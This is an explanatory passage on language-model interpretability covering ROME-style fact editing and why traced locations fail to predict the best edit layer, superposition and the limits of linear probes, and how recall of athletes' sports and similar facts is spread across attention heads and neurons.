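The last row is weak evidence of a defect, since a scrambled name no longer clearly means Slovenia. The failure on rephrased subjects is a real defect, and it happens because their keys differ from the original key. Yan and colleagues measured how similar the two were, using a normalised version of the similarity that determines β. Rephrasing the subject lowered it from 1 to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Adding a long unrelated text left it between 0.2 and 0.9.

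Keys of different subjects can also be too similar. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia for passages whose keys were close to those of unrelated subjects. The closest match to Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe", another basketball player. The closest match to the BMW Z3 was a passage about a Toyota Celica. An edit that relies on these keys can't apply to every name for Michael Jordan without also affecting someone else. Yet ROME scored 96.1% on their test of whether related facts stay unchanged, so standard tests can miss this problem.

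They added a small network that recognises a reworded subject and moves its key towards the edited subject's key. This raised ROME's success on rephrased subjects to 88.0% for wordings used to train the added network and 75.5% for new ones, while the specificity score fell by 1.5 points. The improvement supports their diagnosis, but the need to train a second network to correct the key also means that the model's own key did not reliably identify the subject.

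### Tracing does not predict where to edit

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as confirmation that they had found where facts are stored. On average, their edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, where tracing had also shown the largest effects. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether this match also held for individual facts. If it does, and tracing finds one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 17, edits should work best at layer 5 for the first and layer 17 for the second.

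The researchers took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew. Many of these traced to layers outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer by restoring five neighbouring MLP layers and calculating the share of the lost probability that came back. They then ran ROME separately at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured how much the new answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest rise possible.

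The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

This result may partly reflect a ceiling effect, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. Success on rephrased prompts varied more, but the tracing effect still added only 2.4 percentage points to the 27.9% of the variation that the choice of layer explained. Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, or when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

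Inserting a falsehood may be the wrong test, since it needn't involve the old fact. Hase and colleagues therefore defined four other editing problems and tried each with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of ordinary training with limited weight changes. Their example is the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added to explained variation |
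|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer the model gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, the problem designed to be most like tracing, but even there it helped very little. The result for erasure matters more in practice. Tracing gave almost no help in choosing a layer, although someone who wants to remove a fact would expect knowing its location to help.

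Hase and colleagues still accept that tracing helped identify the last subject token as a good place to edit, on average, but they reject using it to choose the layer for a particular fact.

### Why editing the "wrong" layer works

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. ROME's optimiser searches for a value strong enough to change the final answer. That value stays in the residual stream, so it could outweigh the old information whether that information enters at an earlier or a later layer. Alternatively, every fact might be spread so widely that any edit hits part of it. To check this, they repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The results hardly changed, which favours the first explanation.

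One difficulty is that layers are not freely interchangeable, so it should matter where information enters. The evidence for this is contested. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT as showing that its layers can be swapped with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study as showing that arbitrary swaps do great damage. But overriding only requires that later layers can use the new vector, and the optimiser selects the vector for that.

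Another explanation is that tracing measures something other than storage. It identifies activations that carry enough information to recover an answer after noise has damaged the name, which is a fact about one run of the model on one prompt. The weights are the same for every prompt. Benz and colleagues traced the location of the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL with three wordings and got three different layers:

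| Prompt | Layer |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

If tracing located the weights that hold the fact, rewording the sentence should not move the result by eight layers. Benz and colleagues tried only a handful of facts, and the results tended to fall in the same broad region, so tracing may still indicate a region but not a specific layer. This explanation is also incomplete, because fact forcing uses the same noisy input as tracing and also aims to recover the true answer, yet tracing predicted very little of its success.

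A third possibility is that an edit adds a new route to an answer and leaves the old one in place. Benz and colleagues looked for signs of this by editing Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL. They translated the residual stream into words after every layer. Before the edit, the first hint of South Africa appeared at layer 39 ("Cape", probably from Cape Town), and "South" became the top word at layer 42. After the edit, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. If ROME had changed the birthplace without changing how the model retrieves it, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one.

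Yan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically, arguing that editing adds to the old memory without removing it. However, ROME does replace the edited layer's output at the exact key *k*\*, since *Ŵk*\* equals *v*\*. Other layers' contributions survive, as does the edited layer's response to keys that differ from *k*\*. If the old knowledge remained available by those routes, we would expect the low success rate on reworded names.

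The evidence for a new route is only suggestive, because it rests on one closely examined edit and an idealised proof. A new route also fits well with overriding, in which a strong new signal, added at almost any layer, would outweigh an old one that is still there. Together, the new route and overriding explain why ROME can succeed without having found the fact. They also imply that a changed answer is poor evidence that the old information is gone, which matters to anyone trying to remove a secret or a dangerous instruction.

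### Newer models and other kinds of learning

The site that Meng and colleagues found also appears in newer models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. A diffusion model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. In all four models, the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token had a large effect, though it was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. The best layers to edit overlapped with the traced layers but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them.

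Edits at the same site were much less reliable in some models than in others when the new answer was longer. Park and Jo used MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers, and varied the length of the new answer. With one-token answers, edits succeeded at least 92% of the time in every model. With four-token answers, they succeeded 89% of the time in Llama and 95% in Qwen, but only 27% in LLaDA and 34% in Dream. The optimisation had produced a value that worked when the whole answer was blank, but often stopped working when part of the answer was filled in. In LLaDA, revealing one correct token of a four-token answer made 53% of previously successful edits fail. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers in the optimisation, success on four-token answers rose to 73% in LLaDA and 80% in Dream. So the value that such an edit writes is better understood as a vector that produces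 certain words under certain conditions than as the new fact itself.

The best place to make a change also depends on the method. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B new material by training small sets of added weights (LoRA) in only the early, middle or late layers, or in all of them. They compared five kinds of learning, with 25 invented items for each. For facts, the late layers were the best single region, with 52% of direct questions answered correctly, against 32% for the early layers. Training all layers raised this to 90%, but the model then more often applied what it had learned where it should not. ROME works best in the early or middle layers. The two methods change different weights in different ways, so neither result shows that facts are stored in a single layer.

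The best layers to train differed for other kinds of learning. New words for existing concepts were easiest to teach in the early layers, where training brought the model to 97% on direct questions, but the model used the words in new contexts much better after training in all layers. For rules of behaviour, training the late layers was slightly better for teaching the action, while training the middle layers was clearly better for teaching when not to take it. When only one region was trained, the model applied causal rules and multi-step procedures to new cases best after training in the middle layers.

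Some of these contrasts recurred in other models. In all five models that Ramnauth and Scassellati tested, late layers were better than early ones at carrying facts over to new questions. But which model was used explained more of the variation in the profiles (34%) than the kind of learning did (25%), and they warn against reading the results as evidence of separate modules. Someone editing a model can expect some regions to work better than others for a given task, but has to find them by experiment in each model.

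## More features than dimensions: when directions interfere

Editing a model's facts about Michael Jordan can also affect its facts about another basketball player because the two players' keys overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable under superposition, because the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Theorists can calculate fairly exactly how many features could fit and how well a probe could read them, but these calculations do not establish that language models store facts this way.

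### A toy network

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of features and then restore it. Each feature is a number that is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network turns the list *x* into a shorter list *h*, then tries to rebuild *x*:

*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction that represents feature *i*. *W*ᵀ reads each feature by taking the dot product of *h* with that feature's direction, *b* shifts each reading by a fixed amount, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by the importance the researchers assigned to each feature.

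The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can drop one feature, or it can use positive numbers for the first and negative numbers for the second, with *W* = (1, −1). If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, *h* is 0.8. The second feature's reading is −0.8, which ReLU turns into zero, so the network restores both values exactly. If the features are active at 0.8 and 0.5, *h* is 0.3 and the network outputs 0.3 and 0, so both values are wrong.

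Sharing the dimension therefore causes errors only when both features are active. If each is active 10% of the time, independently, this happens 1% of the time. The average squared error is then about 0.003, compared with 0.031 if the network drops one of two equally important features and always guesses its average value. If both features are always active, dropping one is better, with an error of 0.083 compared with 0.333 for sharing. Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is rarely active. It also depends on the ReLU, without which the reading of −0.8 would count as an error. Elhage and colleagues show that a network without the ReLU never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

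### Pairs, pentagons and tetrahedra

The network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance, and the arrangement it learned depended on sparsity, meaning how often the features were zero. When the features were always active, it represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When they were zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a fully active feature adds 0.31 to each neighbour's reading and −0.81 to the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and the network learns a slightly negative *b* to reduce the positive ones.

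Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

*Dᵢ* = |*Wᵢ*|² / Σⱼ (*Ŵᵢ* · *Wⱼ*)²

Here *Ŵᵢ* is *Wᵢ* rescaled to length 1. A feature in an opposite pair has a fraction of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The fractions clustered at a few values that correspond to regular shapes: 3/4 for a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions), 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for a pair and 2/5 for a pentagon. Different shapes occupied perpendicular parts of the space, so a feature interfered only with others in its own shape. The researchers suspect that this regularity is partly specific to the toy network.

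Features that occur together or exclude each other distort these shapes. The network tended to assign perpendicular directions to features that always occurred together and opposite directions to features that never occurred together. If language models do the same, steering one feature would mostly disturb features from unrelated contexts, and a test that checked only related facts could miss the damage. The overlap between Michael Jordan's key and Kobe Bryant's doesn't fit this pattern, perhaps because each key combines many features and the two players share several.

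*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) extends the analysis of the toy network to large numbers of features and dimensions. Below a critical width (number of dimensions), the network represents only some of the features. Above it, the network represents all of them. Its error then grows roughly with the square of the number of active features and shrinks in proportion to the width.

### Room for billions of directions

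Spaces with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than these small shapes suggest. Suppose someone chooses *m* directions in a space with *d* dimensions by randomly setting each entry to +1/√*d* or −1/√*d*. The dot product of two such vectors is an average of *d* random signs, so it is typically about 1/√*d* in size. The chance that its size exceeds a limit μ is at most 2e^(−*d*μ²/2). Since *m* directions form fewer than *m*²/2 pairs, the chance that any pair exceeds the limit is at most *m*²e^(−*d*μ²/2).

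With up to ten billion random directions in 10,000 dimensions, the chance that any pair overlaps by more than 0.1 is below 2%. Two directions that overlap by 0.1 or less are within 6 degrees of perpendicular. In 100 dimensions, 0.1 is the typical overlap.

Small overlaps can add up. In the worst case, all the overlaps have the same sign. If 20 other features are fully active and each has an overlap of +0.1 with the feature of interest, they add 2 to its reading, twice what the feature itself would add at full strength. With random directions in 10,000 dimensions, the error would usually be around 0.04, because overlaps are typically only 0.01 in size and about half are negative.

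### Adding features in and reading them out

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims:

- Linear representation: the activation is a sum *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + …, where *zᵢ* is the value of feature *i* and *aᵢ* is its representation vector.
- Linear accessibility: each feature also has a probe vector *bᵢ* whose dot product with the activation is within some error ε of *zᵢ*, for every allowed input.

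A feature's probe and its representation vector can differ, as they did for France in the earlier example with cooking. Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's probe and the other features' representation vectors. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction, as do all the probes, yet every reading is accurate. Such cases require long vectors. If all the vectors have a length close to 1 and the allowed error is small, different features must have nearly perpendicular directions. The angle between two features' directions is therefore an unreliable guide to interference unless the lengths are also known.

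The theorem concerns *m* features of which at most *k* are active at once, each with a value between −1 and 1. It compares the number of dimensions needed with and without the second claim:

- With non-linear decoding, about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough.
- With linear decoding, about *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough.
- With linear decoding, at least about (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are necessary.

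The non-linear result comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements. From all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation, its decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

The second result follows from choosing directions at random. If every pair overlaps by less than ε/*k*, then *k* active features shift a reading by less than ε. Keeping all overlaps below μ takes a number of dimensions proportional to log *m*/μ², and setting μ = ε/*k* makes this *k*² log *m*/ε².

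The lower bound is harder to prove because it must cover every possible choice of probes and representation vectors. Garg and colleagues consider the table of dot products between each probe and each representation vector. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank (the number of independent rows) can't exceed *d*. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a large table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere has a high rank. If *d* is too small, every sufficiently large group of features must therefore contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/*k*. Turán's theorem, a result about how many links a network of points can have, then implies that at least 2*k* features interfere this much with some probe. At least *k* of them shift the probe's reading the same way, so the reading is off by more than ε when they are all active.

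### What the numbers mean for a probe

The table below puts numbers into the three formulas, using natural logarithms and ignoring all constants.

| Features (*m*) | Active at once (*k*) | Enough for non-linear decoding | Necessary for linear decoding | Enough for linear decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,400 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 184 | 800 | 2,100 |
| 1 million | 100 | 921 | 20,000 | 138,000 |

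The number of features active at once matters much more than the total number, since a thousand times as many features in total require only about 50% more dimensions for linear decoding. These figures don't describe any real model because they omit large constant factors. For example, the random construction uses about 4*k*² log *m*/ε² dimensions, which is 22,000 rather than 1,400 for the first row with an error of up to 0.5.

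If we take the last row at face value, an activation with 10,000 numbers could determine all million features exactly, yet no set of linear probes could read them all accurately. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. A probe that works on short, simple sentences could also fail on richer text that activates more features.

Adding a constant and a ReLU to the probe barely helps. Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound applies to deciding whether each feature is present, because an increasing function can't separate inputs that the weighted sum puts in the wrong order. (In the toy network, ReLU does lower the average error, by removing small errors on inactive features.) Each neuron in the next layer is a probe of this kind, so the model would need more than one step to use information that only a non-linear decoder can recover.

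The lower bound applies to reading all the features. A reliable probe for a single concept is still possible, because a network could reserve perpendicular directions for a few important features. The bound also requires accuracy for every combination of *k* features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, attributes the limit to this strict requirement and to the number of features active at once. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) uses other criteria for an acceptable error and finds that the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to *k*, not *k*². A monitor that is allowed occasional errors may need far fewer dimensions than one that must never fail.

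Steering also adds interference. Adding ten times a feature's representation vector can shift another feature's reading as much as ten fully active features would, so strong steering can make probes inaccurate even if they work well on ordinary text.

### When two concepts count as independent

Interference is a fault only if the two concepts ought to be independent. Being a poodle should raise the reading for "dog", but being French shouldn't raise the reading for "female". Park and colleagues try to build this distinction into the geometry. They had shown that training doesn't determine the angles between concepts, so they look for a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular.

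To find one, they assume that if someone picks a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to a family of possible inner products, from which they choose the simplest:

⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*v*

Here *C* is the covariance matrix of the words' output vectors, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Using *C*⁻¹ is equivalent to whitening, a change of coordinates after which the output vectors vary equally in all directions. Suppose these vectors have variance 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation. The directions (2, 1) and (2, −1) have an ordinary dot product of 4 − 1 = 3 and are 53 degrees apart. Their causal inner product is 4/4 − 1 = 0, so they are perpendicular under it.

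The same matrix converts a vector for reading a concept into one for changing it. Park and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, differences between matched words pointed in a common direction more than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular, and the pairs that weren't often represented related concepts, such as two verb forms. Adding the converted gender vector to the final activation for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". In a similar test, the gender vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the preference between "king" and "King".

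### Random vectors look perpendicular too

Nearly perpendicular directions are weak evidence that a model has learned which concepts are independent, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* to Park and colleagues' method and to a later extension of it to hierarchies, such as mammals within animals. The extension predicts that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal".

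Golechha and colleagues ran the extension's code on categories filled with unrelated objects, and these looked perpendicular too. So did joy and sadness, which as opposites should point in opposing directions. Replacing the trained model's output vectors with random numbers gave the same result. Whitening contributes to this by spreading the vectors out. If a model had no more words than dimensions, whitening could make all the words' vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented classification of them would pass the test. Real vocabularies are larger, but we should still expect overlaps of about 1/√*d* by chance. For Gemma 2B, the model used in the hierarchy experiments, that is 0.02, so only overlaps clearly below this would count as evidence.

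A test on mathematical concepts also went against the hierarchical prediction. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) used the same kind of vectors in two reasoning models and measured the cosine between a parent concept's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. The predicted cosine is 0, while two unrelated, perpendicular vectors of equal length would give −0.71. The measured cosine was −0.67 to −0.68 with real parents and −0.70 with random concepts in their place, so a concept's vector was hardly more related to its parent's than to a random concept's.

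Several of the original findings still hold. For example, the common direction of matched word pairs does not depend on perpendicularity, and Park and colleagues compared it with random pairs. The departures from perpendicularity may also be informative. In *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), Marinov, Sharma and colleagues accept that whitening can produce near-perpendicular vectors and examine which pairs still overlap. Across 28 language pairs and three models, the overlaps followed how closely related the languages were. Steering along these directions shifted word probabilities but had only a limited effect on the text the models wrote. Whitening also has some practical support, as *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a method for finding features in the output vectors gave meaningful results only after whitening.

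Why two directions are perpendicular matters little for editing a model, because directions that are perpendicular by chance interfere no more than directions that training has separated. The objection removes a reason to think that the geometry shows which concepts are independent in the model, but most pairs of directions still interfere little.

The method applies only at the model's last step and needs pairs of single words that differ in one concept. Golechha and colleagues point out that no such pairs obviously exist for truthfulness, and that even "king" and "queen" differ in their first letter as well as in gender.

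### Whether language models store facts this way

Garg and colleagues assume that activations are sums of feature directions and calculate what that would make possible, but they don't show that training produces such an arrangement. In the toy network, the researchers choose the features, so they can measure superposition exactly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that nobody can do this in a real model, because its true features are unknown. For the same reason, nobody knows how many features are active at once, so it is unclear whether the *k*² limit constrains any existing model.

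The evidence from real models is indirect. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that strong superposition makes a toy network's error fall in inverse proportion to its number of dimensions, and that language models follow the same rule. However, a different mechanism could produce the same curve. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders to recover the individual directions from activations. In 2026, some researchers argued that the field had read too much into superposition.

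Even strong evidence of superposition in activations would not show how the weights store facts. A network doesn't need a separate direction for every fact, because one direction for "Paris" could serve every fact whose answer is Paris. The limits on *m* and *k* therefore apply to what one activation can represent. They don't establish how many subject-answer associations the weights can hold, or whether anyone can change one without changing others.

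## Facts spread over many neurons: athletes and their sports

In 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda tried to trace how a language model's weights turn a name into a fact about the person, looking only at which sports athletes play. Their study, *Fact Finding*, explains how the model assembles an athlete's name and how it later reads off the sport, but mostly not how the layers in between get from the name to the sport. Findings like this helped persuade many researchers that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. In late 2026, several groups argued that neurons are much easier to understand than the field had assumed, but others disputed their figures.

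### From a name to a sport

The team studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers (numbered from 0) and about 10,000 neurons in each. They showed it one example about golf, then gave it an athlete's name and asked for the sport. They kept 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%, though a few of these answers may have been lucky guesses. All of the athletes played baseball, basketball or American football.

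Google DeepMind's researchers worked backwards from the answer. They replaced each component's output with its output for an athlete in another sport, and let the change affect only the final scores. A few attention heads had a large effect. These heads mostly attend from the end of the prompt to the last token of the name, so the sport must already be present there. The most important one, head 20 in layer 16, copies information through a fixed matrix. Combining that matrix with the output vectors for the three sports gives a linear probe that needs no training, because it consists of weights the model already uses to answer. The probe identified the right sport for 98% of the athletes.

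Applied to earlier layers, the same probe was already about 90% accurate at layer 6. It lost little accuracy when the model saw only the name, without the question. The team could also switch off attention from layer 2 onwards with only slight damage. That left a simple account with three stages:

1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the tokens of the name at its last position. For a two-token name, the result is close to a sum of one vector for the first name and another for the surname.
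2. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into an activation from which the sport is linearly readable.
3. Attention heads such as head 20 in layer 16 carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

A stripped-down model that kept only these parts got 85% of the sports right, and up to 94% with more MLP layers. So the sport is linearly readable and the model uses it. The second stage involves about 50,000 neurons, and the team wanted to know what they do.

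### What the lookup has to compute

No weighted sum can do the work of the second stage. If the model represents a name as a first-name vector plus a surname vector, every linear score for basketball obeys

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so the left side should be high, which means at least one of the invented names on the right must score high too. To avoid this, the model has to respond to the combination of two tokens. One neuron could detect the combination by computing ReLU(*m* + *j* − 1), where *m* is 1 if the first name is Michael and *j* is 1 if the surname is Jordan. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith, Keith Jordan and Keith Smith.

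Google DeepMind's researchers first supposed, roughly, that many neurons each recognise a set of full names in a single step and add everything the model knows about those people. If so, the five layers would work in parallel, but cutting the connections between them clearly damaged the model's answers.

The team also measured how much of a neuron's special response to a full name arises in the neuron itself. They took its response to Michael Jordan, subtracted its responses to Michael Smith and Keith Jordan, and added its response to Keith Smith. The neuron described above gets 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while one that only adds *m* and *j* gets 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Among the neurons that directly affect the sport-reading head, a median of only about 23% of this quantity came from the neuron's own non-linear step, because earlier layers had already done most of the combining.

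A third experiment covered nine facts about Michael Jordan. The researchers set each neuron in the five layers to its average value, one at a time, and recorded how the probability of each correct answer changed. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts that are both years, when the NBA drafted him and when he played in the Olympics. A neuron that recognises his name should affect all nine facts. The low correlation is mildly encouraging for editing his sport without changing his other facts. However, changing neurons one at a time can miss effects that appear only when several change together.

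The next hypothesis was that early layers scramble each name into a vector unlike any other name's, as a hash function does in computing, and later layers look up the sport for each scrambled name. This would avoid the problem with Michael Duncan. By the team's measure, most MLP outputs did go 60% to 70% of the way to destroying the additive structure of the names. But with pure scrambling, a probe for the sport would do no better than chance until the lookup began, and the probe's accuracy instead rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The outputs were also larger for known names than for unknown ones. The team kept a partial version of the hypothesis, mainly because it is very hard to disprove.

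One neuron in layer 5 did have a recognisable role, firing more for a baseball player than for another athlete about 89% of the time. Setting its activation to its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which corresponds to the probability of the right answer falling from about 85% to 75%. Part of the neuron's role was to amplify a baseball signal from earlier layers. In news articles it fired in contexts related to baseball and sometimes cricket, but on Wikipedia it also fired on "External" in "External links".

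The researchers concluded that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. It may have little structure to find. A name gives few clues to a person's sport, so the model has to memorise each pair separately, and nothing in training favours arranging the pairs in a way that people can follow.

### Several routes to one answer

The heads that carry facts to the end of the prompt do so even when the question is about something else. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) gave the same model the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of" and found that one head still added "basketball" to the output. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate what each component adds to each word's score, apart from a rescaling step. They could also divide a head's contribution among the tokens it had copied from.

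In prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", four kinds of component raise the score of the right answer:

- Subject heads copy from "Colosseum" and add its attributes, such as Rome and Italy. Some are narrow, and one adds "basketball" but no other sport.
- Relation heads copy from "is in the country of" and add the names of many countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads copy from both places and do both jobs.
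- MLP layers add many answers of the right type.

A simplified example with invented scores shows how the contributions combine:

| Contribution | Rome | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| From the relation | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 4.5 | 2 |

The subject alone would give "Rome", and the relation alone doesn't distinguish Italy from Spain. Their sum gives "Italy". Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern additive, meaning that several contributions all favor the right answer, though each may be too weak or too vague to settle it alone. The pattern also explains why the model's top guesses include other facts about the subject and other answers to the same kind of question.

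The researchers replaced the outputs of the main relation heads with outputs from other prompts to check that these heads do not depend on the subject. Performance did not fall on average, though preliminary results suggested that this independence is weaker in larger models. The dataset was small and handwritten, and most of the evidence comes from one model, but the researchers found similar components in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

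The division of labour resembles the linear map for capitals, in which the constant *b* seemed to encode the question and *Ws* the information about the country. It also complicates monitoring, because a probe for "basketball" at the end of the prompt could activate on a question about Michael Jordan's nationality. The model has put "basketball" there even though it is about to answer "USA". Editing is harder too, because disabling one route leaves the others still promoting the old answer.

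### The case against neurons

A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the observation through a decade of studies. A 2013 study found that neurons in image models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, and a 2020 study found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Researchers at Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

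Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition, and superposition without polysemantic neurons, although the neurons are often taken as evidence of it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, along (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the layer has as many dimensions as features, so there is no superposition. The two directions are perpendicular, so the features do not interfere, and each can be read along its own direction, though not from a single neuron.

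The usual remedy was to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to find better axes. The 2026 studies returned to the neurons and examined what each one adds to the stream as well as what makes it fire.

### One neuron, two Johns

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that contributes to two unrelated facts. It is active when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". The neuron is clearly polysemantic if judged by its inputs, and an automated description of when it fires does not mention John.

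The arithmetic needs one detail about newer models. A neuron in Llama has two lists of input weights, *k*₁ and *k*₂, and its activation is

*n* = SiLU(*x* · *k*₁) × (*x* · *k*₂)

SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, acts as a gate. When *x* · *k*₁ is strongly negative, the neuron adds almost nothing. When the gate is open, the activation can be positive or negative, depending on *x* · *k*₂, so the neuron adds its output vector *w* in some contexts and −*w* in others. The John neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds −*w*.

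As an invented example, suppose that *w* has a dot product of −0.5 with the output vector for "John", and that the neuron's activation is −6 on the Gospel prompt and −4 on the password prompt. The neuron then directly raises the score of "John" by 3 on the first prompt and by 2 on the second. Although the neuron is easy to interpret, it contributes to both facts, so switching it off to weaken the Gospel fact would also remove the 2 points it adds on the password prompt.

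Shone and Dunlap labelled neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which translates them into words, and looked for neurons that add two unrelated concepts at the same time. They found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not count neurons that add one concept when positive and another when negative. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. An interpreter can therefore use nearly the same coordinates throughout, although earlier work had suggested that layers represent concepts in different ways.

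### Distributed facts can be readable

Third, Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which agrees with the athlete study. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. For a fact about the Eiffel Tower, for example, they might represent Paris, France or landmarks.

Researchers had tended to assume that if a fact is distributed across many components, nobody can tell what those components contribute. Shone and Dunlap give evidence against this, at least for what neurons add to the stream. The additive account of recall had already suggested the assumption was wrong, because a head that adds "basketball" is readable even if it supplies only part of an answer.

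Even if the lookup's results are easy to label, the lookup itself remains hard to explain, which is the problem the athlete study could not solve. Knowing that a neuron adds "John" does not explain how its input weights respond to both a password cracker and an evangelist, or how earlier layers recognised either of them.

Readable neurons still have some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add, without any training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. The paper also uses neurons to study whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it.

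Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits, the sets of components that together produce some behaviour, were as sparse when built from neurons as when built with sparse autoencoders. Researchers had used sparse autoencoders partly because they expected a circuit made of neurons to need far too many of them. In one circuit, Arora and colleagues identified neurons that map a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the model's output. Unlike a label alone, this result provides causal evidence about an intermediate step.

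### How few neurons a model needs

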